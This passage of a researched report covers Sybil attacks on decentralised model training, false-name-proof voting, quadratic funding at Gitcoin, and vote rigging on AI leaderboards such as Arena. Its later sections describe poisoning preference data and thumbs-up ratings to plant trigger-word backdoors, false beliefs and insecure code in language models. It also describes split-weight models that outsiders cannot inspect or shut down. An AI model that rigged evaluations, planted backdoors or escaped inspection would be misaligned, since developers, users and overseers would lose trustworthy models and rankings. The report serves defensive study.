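How a network assigns problems also affects whether an attack succeeds. The attack failed when all peers answered the same problems and few of the answers were malicious. But when each peer chose its own problems, reducing the share of malicious peers barely helped, because an attacker supplied every answer to the problems it chose. Giving each problem to several peers therefore seems a sensible precaution, as long as they aren't all Sybils of the same entity.

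### When each peer holds part of the model

Robust aggregation compares several versions of an update, but networks that split one model across peers also pass along results that only one peer has computed. In Agora, a robust rule could replace the averaging among machines that hold the same stage. But each batch of text passes through only one machine per stage. If a Sybil in the second stage sends a corrupted result, the third stage uses it in its own computation, and honest machines further along may appear to be at fault.

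SENTINEL, which places trusted verifiers between stages, is designed to avoid blaming machines for problems that began at an earlier stage. When a verifier flags a result, it signals to later verifiers that the batch is tainted, and they don't count further irregularities in that batch against other machines.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL with a quarter of the machines in each stage maliciously sending zeros in place of their results. The model's final loss was 11.8 without SENTINEL and 3.8 with it, about the same as without an attack. SENTINEL completely missed some attacks that reversed the signs of training signals passing back through the model, but these raised the loss only to about 4.

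Detection was less reliable in larger models. In a test on a model with 4 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, although the final loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the machines it flagged were honest. Flagging so many honest machines would drive away the people an open network depends on.

These tests also represent independent attackers better than Sybils. In most of them, only a quarter of the malicious machines attacked at the same time, whereas one entity can make all its identities attack together. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers acted at once, but beyond that it flagged many more honest machines. It also needs verifiers that everybody trusts and a warm-up period with only honest machines, which lasted 1,000 steps in these experiments. An open network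 has no obvious way to provide either without a central authority.

SENTINEL's other main assumption is an honest majority in every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that this holds with probability at least 1 − ε if the network assigns machines to stages at random and the number of malicious machines is no more than

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d is the number of machines in each. With five stages of 40 machines, the formula gives 99% confidence if at most 44 of the 200 machines are malicious, or 22%. With ten machines per stage, it gives no such assurance for any number of attackers.

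According to Avraham and colleagues, Agora's Authorizer assigns newcomers to stages that are short of machines rather than at random. This keeps training efficient, but an attacker who could predict where newcomers would go might concentrate Sybils in one stage. The guarantee would also weaken if attackers could leave and rejoin until they got the stage they wanted.

### Weights that nobody can collect

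An attacker who keeps rejoining may be trying to steal the model by copying one stage at a time. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to make stages copied at different times incompatible. In a simple example, a model has two stages that multiply their input by 6 and by 5, so the whole model multiplies it by 30. The network doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it triples the first and divides the second by three, giving 36 and about 0.83. The whole model still multiplies by 30, but someone who copied the first stage at the start and the second at the end has a model that multiplies by 5.

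Real stages contain large tables of numbers, which the network changes with random rotations. The attacker now has to copy every stage at nearly the same time. If an attacker controls a fraction p of all machines, and each of S stages exists in b copies, the probability of success within T changes is roughly

(T − 2)(3pb)^S

If there are seven stages with ten copies of each, and an attacker controls one machine in a thousand, the attacker has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of collecting the whole model within a million changes. At one change every 30 seconds, a million changes take almost a year. But the probability scales with the attacker's share of machines raised to the power of the number of stages, so an attacker with ten times as many machines is ten million times as likely to succeed in a given period. By this approximation, someone with one machine in a hundred could expect to collect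 the whole model in less than two days.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by collecting the stages slowly under a series of names, but the method still needs a limit on how many machines one entity controls at once. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker has far too little computing power to hold every stage. They acknowledge that security weakens if many participants are dishonest.

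The method adds little overhead. In tests with small models, the changes left the output almost the same after 10,000 rounds, slowed the model's answers by about 3% and used about 10% more memory. All the tests simulated the network on a single machine, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle internet delays or attackers who exploit them.

Long and colleagues concede that their method also prevents anyone from inspecting the weights or disabling them. Outsiders could still test the model's answers, but these tests can miss a backdoor. Researchers who look for hidden behaviour in a model's internal calculations would need the network's cooperation. People could also run harmful services on such a model without fear that anyone would take it down.

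Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish logs that outsiders can check. This would help only if the participants really were different people. An entity with enough Sybil identities could fill the group, approve its own conduct and outvote anyone who wanted to stop the model.

A split model stops working if every copy of one stage goes offline, so switching it off doesn't require having all its weights. In a network with ten copies of each stage, ten owners could do this together, or an authority that could find them could order them to. In Agora's public run, Pluralis could have done it alone because it ran the first and last stages itself. A network without this central control would be harder for one company to abuse but also harder for anyone to stop.

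## Voting rules when some voters are fake

Stricter identity checks can make it harder for an entity to win a network's votes with Sybil identities. A designer can also look for a false-name-proof voting rule, under which no voter gets a better result by casting extra votes under other names.

Majority rule isn't false-name-proof. If one voter prefers option A and two prefer B, A's supporter can win by creating two more identities. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives this example and also mentions the "New Seven Wonders of the World" poll, in which anyone with an email address could vote online. The organisers also sold extra votes, but opening another email account was much cheaper.

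### Free identities lead to a coin toss

Suppose a rule for choosing between A and B must treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, never make people worse off for voting, and be false-name-proof. Let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A gets a votes and B gets b votes.

- Another vote for A can't lower A's chances, because A's supporters would then do better to stay at home.
- Once A has one vote, another can't raise A's chances, because whoever cast the first would then gain by adding a second.

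So A's chances are the same whether A has one vote or a thousand, and the same reasoning applies to B. P(100, 1) therefore equals P(1, 1), which must be 1/2 because the rule treats the options alike.

If a voting rule must resist fake voters, votes can affect the result only if they all go to one side. The best such rule chooses an option if it gets every vote and otherwise tosses a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, A wins half the time.

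The result is worse with more options. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) proves that every rule meeting these conditions ignores the votes with some fixed probability and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree. With three options, even one that every voter ranks first wins at most two times in three, because a third of the draws leave it out.

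*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers a weaker requirement, under which a rule must resist only attackers who cast the same ballot several times. Even then, no rule without randomness can meet the requirement, treat all options alike and never discourage voting. Rules that favour one option can do better. For example, if a network adopts a proposal only when nobody objects, extra identities are useless, but a single objector can block any proposal.

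### What a price per identity changes

These results assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, worked out the best rule for two options when each extra vote has a cost. Let c be that cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes)

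up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote raises an option's chances by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. With c = 0.15, an option that leads by one vote wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins.

Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other false-name-proof rule meeting their conditions follows the majority more closely. They also proved that the chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is below 1/(2c), and leads that small become rare in large electorates. With c = 0.01, the threshold is 50 votes. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, the lead is below 50 almost 90% of the time with 1,000 voters, but only about 4% of the time with a million.

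The drawback is that c depends on what is at stake. If an identity costs $1 and winning is worth $100 to a voter, c is 0.01. If winning is worth $1 million, c is 0.000001, and only a lead of 500,000 votes guarantees victory. The network also has to know a minimum value of c that holds for every voter, which is difficult when it doesn't know who the voters are.

Voters can also share the cost of extra identities. Suppose c is 0.15 and two people prefer each option. If A's two supporters each cast one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15.

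Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists such coalitions, but it follows the majority much less closely. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins only about 57% of the time in a large electorate, and adding more voters doesn't help.

*TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026), a prototype for making decisions about open-source software, charges a registration fee of 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin) per identity, so a thousand identities cost half a bitcoin. Users can donate money toward a piece of software, but donations don't buy votes.

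Each registration covers every vote in a set period, so the cost per vote falls as the number of votes increases. The prototype doesn't use Wagman and Conitzer's rule either. It accepts a solution once enough users approve, so the fee deters only attackers who would gain less than the identities cost. Verlaan and Pouwelse chose a light check because they had everyday software decisions in mind. They haven't yet tested the system with a real community.

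### Requiring a larger majority for change

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some voters are fake and try to limit what fake voters can do. Their rule favours the status quo, so Conitzer's result does not apply to it. The rule aims to prevent fake voters from forcing a change that most real voters oppose, while still letting real voters make a change that every fake voter opposes.

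Suppose a share s of the votes is fake. In the worst case for the first aim, all the fakes vote for change. A majority of the real voters is more than (1 − s)/2 of all votes, so to be sure of having one, a proposal needs more than

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of all votes. With 100 votes, 20 of them fake, it needs more than 60. Even if all 20 fakes support it, more than 40 of the 80 real voters must then support it too.

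For the second aim, the worst case is that all the fakes vote against change. Real voters have a share of 1 − s, so they can succeed by themselves only if

1 − s > (1 + s)/2

which means that s must be less than one third.

| Fake share of votes | Votes needed for change | Support needed among real voters if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
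| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| one third | more than 67% | impossible |

Shahaf and colleagues write the same threshold as 1/2 + σ/2, where σ is the fake share. They show that any lower threshold would be unsafe and reach the same limit of one third, provided every real participant votes.

A network that votes on a number, such as a fee, can limit the influence of Sybils by discarding enough of the most extreme votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding imaginary votes for the current value and taking the median gives the same protection. Suppose the current fee is 5 and seven honest participants vote for 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, which gives a median of 7. Two Sybils who vote for 100 raise it to 8. Adding two imaginary votes for 5 brings it back to 7. If the Sybils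 vote for 0 instead, the result is 6, which is between the current fee and the honest voters' median.

Abstention makes both aims harder to achieve. Let m be the share of all registered identities that belong to real people who don't vote, and let s now be the fake share of all registered identities. Meir and colleagues proved that a rule can achieve both aims only if

3s + 2m < 1

When 10% of voters are fake, a rule can guarantee both aims only if fewer than 35% abstain. If half or more abstain, no rule can guarantee both aims even without fakes, because everyone who abstained might have opposed the change. Low turnout is common. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

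If the people who vote have the same mix of opinions as those who don't, the condition loosens to 3s + m < 1, meaning fake voters must cast less than a third of the votes. Assuming the same mix is risky because people who care strongly about a proposal are more likely to vote.

The network must also estimate how many voters are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample and adding a margin for error. If 20 of 200 sampled voters are fake, the true share is probably no more than about 14%, so a careful network would require 57% of the votes. But the checkers may miss convincing fakes, as Wikipedia's investigators do. If a network assumes that 10% of voters are fake when 20% are, a proposal can pass with the support of only 45% of real voters.

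If identities are free, an attacker can also add more Sybils after the sample is taken. With 100 real voters and a 60% threshold, 151 Sybils can pass any proposal by themselves. The rule therefore needs another defence to keep the number of Sybils low.

Favouring the status quo is also a poor choice when the status quo is harmful. If a network finds a backdoor in its current model and 20% of its voters are fake, more than 75% of real voters may have to agree to replace the model.

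### Quadratic voting

Ordinary votes don't show how much people care about a decision. Under quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits and can cast several votes on the same question, but V votes cost V² credits. One vote costs one credit, two cost four, and ten cost 100. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so people have a reason to save credits for the questions they care about most.

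Quadratic voting strongly rewards splitting credits among fake identities. One identity with 100 credits can cast ten votes, but 100 identities with one credit each can cast 100. In general, dividing a budget equally among n identities multiplies the number of votes by √n. If a network gives every new identity its own credits, an attacker gains even more.

Some blockchain projects have considered giving an account with w tokens √w votes, to reduce the power of large holders. Supporters have argued that transaction fees would discourage holders from splitting their tokens across several accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) showed that fees aren't enough to prevent this.

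If opening an account and voting with it costs c tokens, an attacker gets the most votes by leaving c tokens in each account, which means spending half the budget on fees. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of one token, the attacker can open 5,000 accounts with one token each and cast 5,000 votes. An honest holder with 10,000 tokens in one account casts 100 votes. Raising the fee to four tokens only halves the attacker's votes, to 2,500.

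Doubling the attacker's tokens doubles its votes at either fee. Influence is then proportional to wealth, as it is when votes depend directly on stake, but only for people who split their tokens across accounts. Bennett and colleagues proved that an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to its tokens under any rule based only on account balances, as long as some balance earns a vote and total fees rise in proportion to the number of accounts. Charging a higher fee for each additional account could stop this but, like a cap on stake, would require knowing who owns which accounts.

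To see what such an attack would cost, Bennett and colleagues recalculated ten recent votes from each of five large blockchain organisations, including Uniswap and Arbitrum. They estimate that under quadratic voting, an attacker could have won a $300 million vote at Uniswap for about $75,000. With the same money in a single account, the attacker would have had only 0.4% of the votes needed. These figures describe a worst case in which only the attacker splits its tokens across accounts. If everyone did, quadratic voting would have little effect on who wins.

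Limiting each person to one identity, for example with personhood credentials, stops this kind of splitting, but voters can still collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a funding programme whose voters can't divide their votes among accounts. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different projects. If they vote separately, each gives their own project ten votes. If they collude and each divides their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes.

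### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, applied the same idea to donations. People tend to give too little to projects that benefit everyone, such as free software, because they can use them without paying. Under quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up donations so that a project with gifts c₁, c₂ and so on receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A single gift of $100 counts as $100, so the sponsor adds nothing, while a hundred gifts of $1 count as $10,000, so the sponsor adds $9,900. The formula is meant to reward broad support, but one donor can get the same $9,900 by splitting $100 among a hundred identities.

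Two identities are enough to make a profit. According to *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), a project owner who donates $100 to their own project as two gifts of $50 receives $200 if the sponsor's money is unlimited. Two real project owners with $100 each can get the same result without fake identities if each gives $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's. If one of them breaks the agreement, the other loses $50.

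Sponsors' money is limited in practice, so whatever Sybils gain comes from other projects. Suppose the sponsor has $10,000 and an honest project has 50 donors who give $4 each. The formula would add $9,800 to that project and $9,900 to the attacker's. Both amounts are then scaled down to fit the budget, and the attacker gets about $5,025. If the attacker had given its $100 as a single gift, it would have received none of the sponsor's money.

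### Gitcoin's experience

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and similar projects, adopted quadratic funding soon after the method was invented. It vets projects by hand and runs rounds in which sponsors usually provide $50,000 to $200,000 (Miller, Weyl and Kanich 2025, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*). Most rounds limit the share of the money any one project can receive.

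In one round, a project called Crypto Babes Club received donations from 207 accounts. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* reports that the accounts all appeared at about the same time, gave similar amounts, and donated to nothing else. If each had given $1, the formula would have valued their $207 at $42,849. Gitcoin treats this as a Sybil attack. The pattern is strong evidence of one, although real fans who joined to support a single project might look similar.

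Gitcoin first tried to make convincing fake identities hard to create. Its Passport, now called Human Passport, links an account to outside evidence, such as online activity, biometrics or other people's vouching. Verlaan and Pouwelse point out that the system therefore depends on the platforms that supply the evidence. Gitcoin later added software that estimates whether an account is genuine, which left users with less to do. Gitcoin's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* describes this check as apparently quite effective when combined with a new formula that gives similar donors less weight. It also states that no version of quadratic funding can stop every Sybil attack using donation data alone.

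GG20, a set of funding rounds in 2024, used both defences. According to Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, 35,109 "unique donors" gave about $633,000 to 629 projects, and sponsors added $1.65 million. The average account gave $18 and brought in another $47 from sponsors. At that rate, anyone who could donate to their own project through fake accounts would make a good profit.

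These donors are accounts, so their number includes any Sybils that passed the checks, and estimates of fraud would miss those Sybils too.

### Discounting donors who behave alike

The new formula builds on a property of quadratic funding, which effectively pays for pairs of donors. Multiplying out the square gives the original gifts plus 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors i and j. A hundred donors who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair brings in $2, which adds up to the sponsor's $9,900.

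Pairwise matching, which Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested, reduces the payment for pairs who support the same projects. Let S be the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both donors support. The formula multiplies the pair's payments by

M / (M + S)

where M is a constant that the organisers choose. However much the two donors give, they can't bring in more than 2M between them. With M = $10, two donors who each give $10,000 to the same project attract about $20, compared with $20,000 under the ordinary formula.

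This works well against a few wealthy colluders but poorly against a large number of Sybils, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of identities. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to donate and M is $10. Before any scaling to fit the sponsor's budget, the results are:

| Attacker's identities | Ordinary match | Pairwise match |
|---|---|---|
| 10, giving $1,000 each | $90,000 | $891 |
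| 1,000, giving $10 each | $9,990,000 | $4,995,000 |

Cluster matching treats a group of similar donors more like a single donor. The simplest version adds up the gifts within each group before taking square roots. If a hundred Sybils give $1 each and the software puts them all in one group, their gifts count as (√100)² = $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. Gitcoin's version, connection-oriented cluster matching, also reduces the payment for two groups if their members have ties to each other.

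Both discounts also work against collusion, because they depend on how donors behave rather than on who controls the accounts. If a project pays a hundred real people to donate to it and they give to nothing else, cluster matching discounts them just as it would a hundred Sybils.

An attacker can respond by making its identities look less alike, for example by having each give small amounts to different projects. If the software sorts the hundred Sybils into ten equal groups, their $100 counts as $1,000. The attacker again gains from splitting, but now has to create convincing groups instead of single accounts. Gitcoin acknowledges that its formula reduces the effect of Sybils but doesn't eliminate it.

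The discount can also hurt real communities. Suppose a hundred people who speak a rare language each give $1 to a project that collects text to train a model in that language. They know one another and support no other project, so cluster matching may value their gifts at $100, although all of them would benefit. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* describes collusion as perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding, because preventing it conflicts with building communities.

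Miller and colleagues, who designed Gitcoin's formula, argue that close groups have too much influence without a discount. The case for ordinary quadratic funding assumes that donors care only about their own benefit. Suppose one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who donate out of sympathy. With enough friends, nearly all of the sponsor's money goes to the project that benefits one person.

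That argument is convincing when donors are doing somebody a favour, but not when they all need the project themselves, and donation records don't show which is the case. Gitcoin goes further in defending the discount, arguing that the donors to Crypto Babes Club would have been "really misaligned with the larger community" even if they were real. By that standard, a minority with unusual needs could lose funding only because others don't share those needs. Bridging methods, which give weight to agreement among people who usually disagree, raise a similar concern.

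Organisers seem to prefer the new formula. Miller and colleagues report that 89% of Gitcoin's rounds used it in the year and a half after its introduction, distributing just over $4 million. Of the eight volunteer round managers they interviewed, six complained that the old formula favoured the most popular projects, and the volunteers generally thought the new one distributed money more fairly. But the researchers were evaluating their own design, and neither the interviews nor the adoption rate measures how many Sybils the formula stopped. They didn't interview donors or project owners, because these people might favour whichever formula gave their own projects more money, so the study has no direct testimony from communities that lost money under the discount.

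## Fake votes and feedback in ranking and tuning models

Public votes also rank AI models, and developers, buyers and investors pay attention to the results. Arena runs the best-known ranking. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later used the name LMArena. It is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

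### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous.

A model's share of wins would be a poor guide to its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score R such that

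P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

Suppose models A and B have each won 60 of 100 votes against model C and have never faced each other. Both score 70 points above C, so they tie. Someone then casts ten fake votes for C against B. B has now won 60 of 110 votes and is 32 points above C, so A leads B by 39 points without receiving any new votes.

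Small changes in score can change a model's rank because many models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th about 58% of the time. That is a score gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found such rankings fragile even without an attacker.

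### Two studies of vote rigging

The platform hides the models' names to stop people from favouring one, but models have recognisable writing styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple software to identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. They told the platform about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences.

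They then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the software detected the target model, so most prompts led to no vote:

| Change in rank | Fake votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd (attacking the leader) | 557 | 35,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. Their simulated attacker also voted on matches between other models, which can help the target just as votes for C helped A in the example above. They replayed about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, the target models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker manipulated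 only the target's own matches. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

These were simulations, and some assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the average gain was three to five places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2,000 manipulated votes could move many models up two or three places on a leaderboard with 100,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. This suggests that a similar rise on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, would take about 100,000 manipulated votes.

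Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to raise a model's rank without dishonest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can submit prompts in Hungarian and vote for whichever answer is better. In a simulation with up to 10,000 added votes, this moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Tests for dishonest voting would not detect it, because every vote is sincere. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but this requires someone to decide how much Hungarian should count in the ranking.

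### Raising the cost of a vote

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + cost of the recognition software

where N is the number of prompts or votes, m is the number each account may submit, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences, the software is the only substantial cost, at about $440.

If users must sign in, an attacker has to buy accounts, and a limit on votes or prompts per account forces the attacker to buy more of them. If an account costs $1 and allows 100 prompts, the attack that needs 206,000 prompts takes 2,060 accounts and costs $2,060. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every prompt would add about $1,000, at half a cent each.

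Not counting votes on repeated prompts would make the attack much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that training the software to recognise a model's answer to a new prompt costs about $2.20, or $453,000 for 206,000 prompts. But this may not stop the target model's developer, who has the most to gain and can build a hidden mark into the model's answers to identify them.

A site can also look for people who vote unusually. Huang and colleagues compared each voter's choices with those of typical users. This caught attackers who voted at random on matches that didn't involve their target, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly altered scores helped catch the second group, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone.

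Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending users who repeatedly abstained or declared ties removed 80% of the gain from an attack that abstained whenever the target wasn't playing.
- A test for unusual voters worked until attackers mixed in some normal votes. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain.
- Discarding surprising results, such as wins by a model with less than a 30% chance, still left the better attacks with a gain of six or seven places.

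The third defence doesn't depend on knowing who controls an account, so opening more accounts doesn't defeat it. But it also throws out honest votes for an underrated model, which makes mistakes in the ranking harder to correct.

Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people to vote, which would be almost impossible to prevent.

The platform already had bot protection, limits on voting and checks for malicious users before this research. In January 2025 it was adding sign-in and another automated bot check. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explains how Arena lists and samples models but not how it checks voters. Arena's help page invites people to vote as often as they like.

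At the time of Huang's study, the platform knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. Later in 2025, someone claimed online to have manipulated the live site, but the claim remains unverified. In an archived discussion, gwern, a pseudonymous writer, pointed out that the platform didn't say it had blocked this attack, only that an attacker might not notice when it filters out their votes.

### One developer with many entries

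A developer can also influence a ranking by entering many models instead of casting many votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million matches and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Developers could see how their variants scored and publish only the best result.

These variants had a similar effect to Sybil identities because they gave one developer many chances to get a lucky score. They were not quite Sybil identities, since the platform knew who had submitted them, although voters didn't. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

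Arena replied that the identical copies' scores didn't really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from the error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% confidence intervals and the errors were independent, the better of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 16, and the best of 27 about 21.

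The size of the advantage depends on how many votes each variant receives. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants but about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes come in. Arena's estimate seems more realistic for models with that many votes, but even 11 points could move a model up three or four places near the top.

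Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the cooperation of large developers. Arena also denied favouring those developers, saying that anyone could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

Meta caused a separate problem with Llama 4 by entering a version customised to appeal to voters. The platform said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force that April, requires a developer that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release publicly.

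Arena still lets developers test multiple variants privately. If a developer releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the variant has collected enough new votes. Arena has not adopted two of the main proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every variant's score and to set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

New votes correct for luck, but not for the extra data a developer gets by entering many variants. Arena shares conversations with the developers of the models it tests. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

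### Rankings that ignore copies

A voting rule has independence of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome, apart from which copy wins. This is the counterpart of false-name-proofness, which concerns extra voters rather than extra candidates.

Hays and colleagues proved that Arena's ranking method lacks this property even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters perfectly. As long as the number of votes is limited, each copy gets its own random error and therefore another chance to come first. Suppose n developers each enter one equally good model, and one of them then increases its entries to k. That developer's chance of winning rises from 1/n to

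k/(k + n − 1)

With ten developers, five entries raise the chance from 10% to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's data from January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. Copies helped most on specialised leaderboards, where each pair of models had received few votes.

A developer can also raise its model's rank by adding copies of other developers' models. If its model does unusually well against a weaker opponent, copies of that opponent give the model more easy wins than its rivals get. Fleisig and colleagues found that ten such copies could raise a model by as many as 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

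Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't need to detect copies. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical models, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X gets 1,052 points from the votes and Y, by luck, gets 1,069, the rule cuts Y to 1,052. The developer's best score is therefore always X's, the same as if it had entered X alone.

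A developer may not know which of its models is best, or may rank them dishonestly to protect one that could win a smaller category. One version of the rule therefore ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models. A harder problem is that Arena has to know which models belong to the same developer. If a developer entered Y through another company, the rule would treat X and Y as competitors and leave both scores unchanged.

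### Poisoned preferences

Human judgments can also change a model directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Someone who supplies false preferences can poison that training.

According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier work found that poisoning 1% to 5% of the preference data was enough to steer a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a dishonest annotator reverses some preferences so that a trigger word makes the model write unusually long answers. It also describes tests in which a backdoor often responded to variations of its trigger that weren't in the training data.

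Learning a poisoned preference doesn't always change how a model behaves on new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. After training, two models preferred the hostile answer in about 99% of those pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. Both models also improved on a helpfulness benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have had reason to keep the poisoned data.

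Later training on clean preferences can also undo earlier poisoning, but developers can't rely on this. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples in an earlier training stage produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and that later training on clean preferences deactivated it. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in the first stage of training survived later clean training.

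### Planting false beliefs with thumbs-up ratings

Paid annotators are relatively easy to identify and check, but many chatbots also ask anyone with an account to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model something false through such ratings.

The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can phrase questions so that the model sometimes answers falsely. The attacker then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the correct ones. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the false claim to other users who ask about the subject normally.

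Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 7 billion parameters, mixing the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback:

| What the attacker wanted | Attacker's share of the ratings | How often the model did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a false claim about an invented animal (multiple choice) | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| Choose false financial news (multiple choice) | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
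| Write code with a particular security flaw | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| State false claims in its own words | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. The insecure code is the most worrying result, because the model wrote it in response to open-ended requests. Planting false claims was much harder. In the smaller tests, the model did not repeat them when it had to answer in its own words, even when they made up 40% of the feedback.

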